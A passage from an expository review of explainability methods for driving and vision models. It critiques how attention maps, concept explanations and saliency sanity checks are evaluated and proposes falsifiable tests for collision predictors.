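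An rsbench experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues shows that concept names can be arbitrary. Models saw images of four digits, each 0 or 1, and had to tell whether the number of ones was odd. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 leaves the answer unchanged. Over five runs, DPL answered correctly 99% of the time but identified only 51% of the digits correctly, which is about chance. The team sees this as a sign that training does not favor the correct reading.

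Even with accurate concepts, the final layer's weights can be unstable. If pedestrians and crosswalks always appear together in the training clips, the layer can put a weight of 4 on pedestrians, 4 on crosswalks, or 2 on each. All three options give the same risk scores on those clips but different explanations. On a road with an empty crosswalk, they would add 0, 4 or 2 to $z$, so the choice also affects when the alarm goes off. Retraining only the final layer on different samples of clips would reveal such pairs, and clips that contain one concept without the other would show which weights are right.

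## Judging explanations by eye, and how that compares with measuring them

Many driving papers support their explanations with a figure of a few frames, the model's attention maps or top concepts, and a comment on how sensible they look. Looking at examples is quick and sometimes reveals problems nobody would have thought to test for. But people can usually find a story that fits a picture, whatever the model did, so the story counts as evidence only if some other picture would have contradicted it.

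### Maps that look sensible

*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) tried to make attention maps easier to read. It used ChauffeurNet, a network that predicts the path a self-driving car should take. The network's input is a stack of top-down drawings of the scene, with separate layers for the road map, the traffic lights and the other road users. An ordinary attention layer highlighted almost everything that might matter and made the predicted paths less accurate. Kim and Bansal compressed the attended features into a single vector, which forces the network to be selective. A separate branch without attention supplies background information such as lane geometry.

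The new maps were much sparser, and the paths were slightly more accurate than the original network's. To measure sparsity, Kim and Bansal used entropy,

$$S(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight on cell $i$ of a 50 × 50 grid. Entropy is 0 when one cell has all the weight and about 7.8 when all 2,500 cells have the same weight. A map that put all its weight on one random cell would get a perfect 0, so entropy measures only how easy a map is to read.

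The evidence that the maps are right comes from examples. Attention falls on stop signs, crosswalks, cars ahead that make the car brake, and parked cars along narrow roads. As Kim and Bansal say, this is plausible evidence of what triggered the behavior. But the maps are harder to interpret because lane geometry can also affect the path without going through the attention layer, so a road that is dark on the map may still have mattered.

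They also altered some scenes. When they removed the vehicles, attention moved to a stop sign, and when they turned a red light green, it moved to the vehicles ahead. They conclude that the model focuses on the correct cues. But a map that just marked the most conspicuous thing left in the scene could have changed in the same way. The change in the predicted path would be better evidence, and ChauffeurNet is well suited to measuring it because its input is a drawing, so deleting a car leaves an ordinary empty road and no missing area to fill in.

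The paper also shows failures, such as maps that don't highlight the oncoming lanes at an intersection. Kim and Bansal say that either the model didn't use those lanes or the map failed to show that it did. The same doubt applies to the paper's successes, because a stop sign highlighted on the map might not have affected the predicted path. Comparing the predicted paths with and without the oncoming cars would help show which explanation is right for the intersection.

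In *Reason induced visual attention for explainable autonomous driving*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021) drew conclusions from even fewer pictures, showing only two sample images. They trained a network on BDD-OIA images to write reasons such as "obstacles on the left lane", with an attention map for each word. Because the maps also covered distant vehicles, they concluded that the network has no concept of distance. That may be true, but they could have tested it by counting how often the network wrongly reports an obstacle when the only vehicles in the next lane are far away.

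They also noticed that the map covers both the left and right sides when the network writes "left" or "right". They suggest that the network understands "left" by also working out which side is "right". But a map for "left" that covered only the left side would also have looked like evidence of understanding.

### Drops and spikes in attention

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of reading to attention over time. Its model starts with 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway". Some came from the language model GPT-3.5 and others from human descriptions in NuScenes, a dataset of city driving. CLIP scores how well each description matches each frame. Longformer, a transformer for long sequences, takes these scores, along with the car's past speed, steering angles and distances to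 the vehicle ahead. It predicts either the steering angle or that distance.

The team plotted the Longformer's attention over time for three clips from Comma2k19, a dataset of mostly highway commuting. In the first clip, attention drops during a lane change, which they take as a sign that the model correctly identified a critical event and detected that some features had become less relevant. In the second, attention spikes as the car passes a trailer, and in the third it spikes at a junction in the rain. They take both spikes as signs that the model detected something important. They suggest using attention to decide when to show the driver an explanation.

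This interpretation is hard to refute because a change in either direction counts in its favor. A spike in attention during the lane change would have meant that the model "noticed" it, and a drop beside the trailer would have meant that other features became "less relevant". In the first clip, the camera car changes lanes according to the paper's text, but the leading car does according to the caption. The drop in attention seems to fit both versions.

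Coincidences are also common. Suppose that attention rises or falls sharply six times in a one-minute clip, and a reviewer accepts any change within two seconds of an event. If the four-second windows around these changes don't overlap, they cover 24 of the 60 seconds, so a moment chosen at random has a 40% chance of a match. About 20 of 50 random moments would match, so a figure with three matching examples could consist entirely of coincidences.

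A testable version of the claim would state the direction of the change in advance, such as "attention drops within one second after the lead car leaves the lane". The team could then count how often attention drops after every such lane change in the test videos, and how often it drops after random moments with no lane change. If drops were equally common in both, the claim would be wrong.

Even a reliable pattern would show only that attention is related to lane changes. To find out whether the prediction depends on those frames, someone would have to mask them and measure how much the predicted distance changes.

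### Correct descriptions and useful concepts

Echterhoff and colleagues also had crowdworkers check the concepts in 50 clips each from NuScenes and Comma2k19. For each clip, they listed the three concepts that most often ranked among the top ten over 20 frames. Three crowdworkers watched the clip and said how many of those concepts were correct. A majority judged at least one concept correct in 94% of the NuScenes clips and 90% of the Comma2k19 clips.

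| Correct concepts (individual reviews) | NuScenes | Comma2k19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| One | 30% | 32% |
| Two | 38% | 34% |
| All three | 23% | 19% |

These reviews imply an average of 1.75 correct concepts out of three for NuScenes and 1.57 for Comma2k19, or 58% and 52%. The headline figures are much higher because they require only one of the three concepts to be correct. If each concept had an independent 50% chance of being correct, at least one of the three would be correct 87.5% of the time.

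The study also lacks a baseline. The description "vehicles in close and medium proximity" would be correct for a large share of highway clips, whatever the model did. Showing workers the concepts from a different clip would reveal how much of the score comes from these generic descriptions.

The team also compared the words in the concepts with those in the NuScenes scene descriptions, and reports that the top three concepts correctly explained 81% of scenes. But some of the concepts came from NuScenes descriptions, which makes shared words more likely.

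Both tests check whether the concepts describe the scene, not whether they affected the predicted distance. The top concepts are the descriptions that CLIP matches most closely to the frames, regardless of how much they influenced the Longformer. If training leaves CLIP unchanged, the list would be the same even with an untrained Longformer that makes useless predictions.

The experiment with smaller concept lists comes closer to testing whether the model needs particular concepts. The team drew random subsets of the 643 and measured the average absolute error of the predictions:

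| Number of concepts | Steering, Comma2k19 | Distance, Comma2k19 | Steering, NuScenes | Distance, NuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.38 | 3.48 | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| 48 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 4.01 |
| 643 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |

On Comma2k19, 100 randomly chosen concepts predicted distance better than all 643 (0.22 against 0.97). Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that many concepts are near-duplicates, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk", and that others, such as particular road signs, are too small to see in the images.

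The result suggests that no particular concept is necessary for the model to predict distance well. A random list of 100 concepts includes any given concept only 16% of the time, and two such lists would share about 16 concepts on average. Two models that predict equally well could therefore explain the same clip with mostly different concepts.

The experiment doesn't show that the concepts are meaningless, because a random 100 could still cover most of the important meanings if the full list contains many near-duplicates. All the subsets also came from a list of driving concepts, so the experiment can't replace the random-word control described earlier.

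The errors may also depend heavily on how well training happened to go. When the Longformer received CLIP's image vector directly, its distance error on Comma2k19 was 7.95. The concept scores are computed from such a vector. If both versions used the same CLIP model, the scores can't contain any information the vector lacks, so the large difference in error must come from how easily the Longformer learns from each input. The table gives one result per size, so it doesn't show how much the numbers would change with another random draw or training run.

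A model could also rely on the past distances instead of the concepts. This experiment uses Comma2k19 at four frames per second, so a gap that closes at one meter per second changes by only 0.25 meters between frames. A model could predict the next distance quite accurately by repeating the last one. Replacing all the concept scores with their averages would show how much they contribute to the prediction.

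### Scrambling the network

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this with two randomization checks. In the first, they compared maps of the same image before and after replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and also one at a time. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

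In the first check, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly. Maps from Guided Backprop, which computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop maps by Grad-CAM maps, also stayed almost the same. The maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any trained model. A viewer can easily mistake an outline of a pedestrian for evidence that the network recognized the pedestrian.

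Integrated gradients and the product of input and gradient gave mixed results. Their maps kept the visible shape of the object after scrambling, but the signs changed. A linear model with four pixels shows why:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weights | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Map from trained weights | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
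| Random weights | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Map from random weights | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The map multiplies each pixel by its weight, so a black pixel gets zero whatever its weight. If a display omits the sign of each value, both maps highlight pixels 3 and 4. In a night scene, headlights and lane markings could stand out in the same way even if the network had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate ones when the network was trained on random labels.

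Later work found several problems with the checks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out one of them, which is that the results depend on the task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. The maps would then look alike even if the method does respond to differences between networks.

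They therefore built tasks in which the correct map was known. In one, each image contained two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but mainly the relevant one for the trained network, so it would pass the check on this task. A busy street is more like this task than like a single digit, but a clip of one car on an empty highway could have the same problem as the digit.

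In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise the opposite concern, that bad maps can pass. The usual measure of similarity depends on how strongly the two maps vary together. Two maps of random noise don't vary together, so noise gets an almost perfect score on the check. Noisy gradient maps also score better for the same reason.

They also argue that good maps should often stay partly the same after layers are scrambled. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, scrambling only the later layers can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling. Skip connections can also carry information past a scrambled layer. In a ResNet-34, outputs before and after scrambling a layer were often clearly correlated, so the network itself had not changed completely.

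Binder and colleagues found that weight-scrambling checks and removal tests can rank methods in opposite orders. Guided Backprop did worse than plain gradients when they scrambled the model's weights, but much better when they blurred regions of the image and recorded the model's output. This is a reason not to reject a method because of one check, but it doesn't prove that Guided Backprop is faithful, because removal tests have problems of their own.

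Whether a map passes a randomization test can also depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that a transformer's built-in maps before and after all the weights were randomized had a cosine similarity of 0.963, so the map clearly seems to fail by that measure. However, only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. Both can happen when maps are smooth. For example, suppose two maps each have 100 patches, with a value of 1.5 on ten and 1 on the rest. Even if the maps share none of their ten bright patches, their cosine similarity is 110/112.5, or 0.98.

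Most attention maps should easily pass a test that checks whether they change when the network's weights are scrambled, because the network computes the maps directly from those weights. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) found that scrambling the attention layers destroyed its maps. This shows that the maps depend on those layers, but it doesn't show that the maps identify what produced the output. The BADAS-2.0 heatmap, for example, doesn't depend on the small network that computes the risk score.

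Researchers still use the checks, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that scrambling the last three layers of a network barely changed one method's maps (a rank correlation of about 1.00), and it treats the check as a complementary diagnostic because of the check's known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems too strong if it means that every map must change a lot, since a map can stay the same when the scrambled part of the network made little difference.

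A map can depend on the learned weights and still not look right. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks on chest x-rays and photographs of pets. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights but didn't consistently make them match the regions people had marked. Some accurate models produced maps that barely overlapped those regions. In one x-ray dataset, the marked regions covered only 1.4% of the image on average, so a random map would score close to zero there.

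### What drivers learned from concepts

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped people predict a model's mistakes. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested concept explanations in a real self-driving car from the company Motional. The car drove on a closed course or private lot with an experienced safety driver.

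The car's planner scores 146 possible paths and picks the best one. The team replaced its final layer with a concept layer and a new scoring layer, turning the planner into a concept bottleneck model. They trained the new layers to recognize concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" while making the same choices as the original planner. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1%, but the model recognized the concepts poorly, with an average precision of 23% and an F1 of 0.31.

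Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the planner's choice depends only on the concept scores. The choice does depend only on those scores, but the concept names attached to them are often wrong, with a precision of 23%. The display also showed scores only for the chosen path. The planner chooses by comparing paths, so if the scoring layer were linear, a concept with the same score for every path would not affect the choice. The display could then show 90% for "approaching stopped vehicle" even though that concept played no part in the decision.

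In the first of three events, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pickup zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car farther from some parked cars, the score fell and the car drove on. This supports the explanation that the parked cars caused the stops, though moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the zone. For this event, the team used a different version of the system, in which the concept scores have no effect on the original planner that drives the car, so the result is evidence that the score was informative but not that it caused the stop.

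In the second event, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place, with a similar rise in the score. This is a good experiment because the car could easily have kept going without the cone, and the result shows that the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. To test the concept itself, the team could have set its score to a low value for every path and checked whether the planner still chose to stop.

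In the third event, the car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and started self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that this caution was wise because the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. However, the cyclist concept had an F1 of 0.00 on held-out data, so a low score was a reason to investigate but poor evidence about any particular cyclist.

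The team then showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. One group saw the concept explanations, and the other read that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea. Average agreement was 3.37 with concepts and 5.46 without.

This shows that the explanations changed people's minds, but not that people could tell a good explanation from a bad one. The driver's first idea was wrong in every event, so anyone who simply believed the display would get a good result. In a fourth event, the car braked for no apparent reason while "approaching stopped vehicle" was active. Participants who saw the explanation again rated the driver's idea significantly lower, but the team later found that the explanation had also named the wrong cause. The car had braked because of a fault in the part that generates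 possible paths, not because of the concept, and the team left the event out of the main results.

The test would be fairer if it included events where the driver's first idea was right. Researchers could also ask participants to predict what the car will do next, which is closer to what a safety driver needs to know.

Neither this study nor the crowdworker study tested whether people can spot a model that relies on a false cue. To test this, researchers could train two collision predictors, one on normal footage and one on footage in which a date stamp appears only in crash clips. Participants would see explanations for random clips and decide which predictor they would trust on new footage, which would have no date stamps. A control group would see only the risk scores. The researchers wouldn't mention date stamps to either group, because real developers don't know in advance which false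 cue to look for.

### From a hunch to a test

Inspection is good at finding things that nobody thought to measure. Pictures first suggested that the network for classifying doctors and nurses was using faces and hairstyles, and they revealed the bright corner on every wafer map from one network. A predefined list of tests probably wouldn't include either. Kenny and colleagues suspected a phantom vehicle only because they saw an unexpected concept on the display.

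Judging by eye is much less reliable for showing that an explanation is correct. If a map peaks on the right object in only 30% of clips, the developers can still fill a figure with nine good examples after looking at about 30 clips. Nine randomly chosen clips would all look good only about once in 50,000 tries. Appearance can also mislead when the examples aren't selected for how they look. In one case, two methods with the same average deletion score produced quite different-looking maps of a breast MRI.

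Developers can use inspection to find a hypothesis and then test it on new clips. For a collision predictor, the procedure could go like this:

1. Draw clips at random from four groups (correct alerts, false alarms, missed events and quiet driving), and look at the explanations for all of them.
2. Write down one claim about the model, with a direction and a result that would disprove it.
3. Draw a new random set of clips to which the claim applies.
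4. Remove the object or overwrite the concept score in each clip, and make a matching change that shouldn't matter.
5. Report the result for every clip, including those that contradict the claim.

Suppose the maps in the first set often peak on the lead car's brake lights. The developers could write down the claim that, in more than half of alerts with a braking car ahead, darkening the brake lights lowers the risk score more than darkening an equally large part of the same car. They then test 60 new alerts. If the brake lights have the larger effect in 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 63% to 84%, which supports the claim. If they have the larger effect in 33, the interval is about 42% to 67%, and the claim remains unproven.

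The comparison with another part of the same car matters because any edit might lower the score. The earlier precautions for removal tests also apply, such as trying a second replacement, recording the value before the final squashing step, and removing two hazards together if either alone could keep the score high.

The fourth step is easier for concept scores. For the model by Echterhoff and colleagues, developers might claim that lowering the score for "vehicles in close and medium proximity" increases the predicted distance. Because the concept list contains near-duplicates, they should lower all the similar concepts together. As a control, they should change an equal number of unrelated concepts by the same amount.

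Reviewing a random sample of clips can also put an upper bound on how common a visible problem is. If reviewers look at 60 random clips and never see the map peak on the date stamp, they can be about 95% confident that this happens in fewer than 5% of the clips they sampled from. The bound applies only to the maps, since the model could still use the date stamp without the map showing it.

The same clips can be used to test how far to trust reviewers' judgment. Before anyone runs the removal test, reviewers look at each map and name the road user they think raised the score most. The developers then remove each road user in turn and count how often the reviewers were right. A second group should make the same guesses from the video alone. If the reviewers with maps aren't right more often than this group, the maps add nothing to what people can already see in the video.
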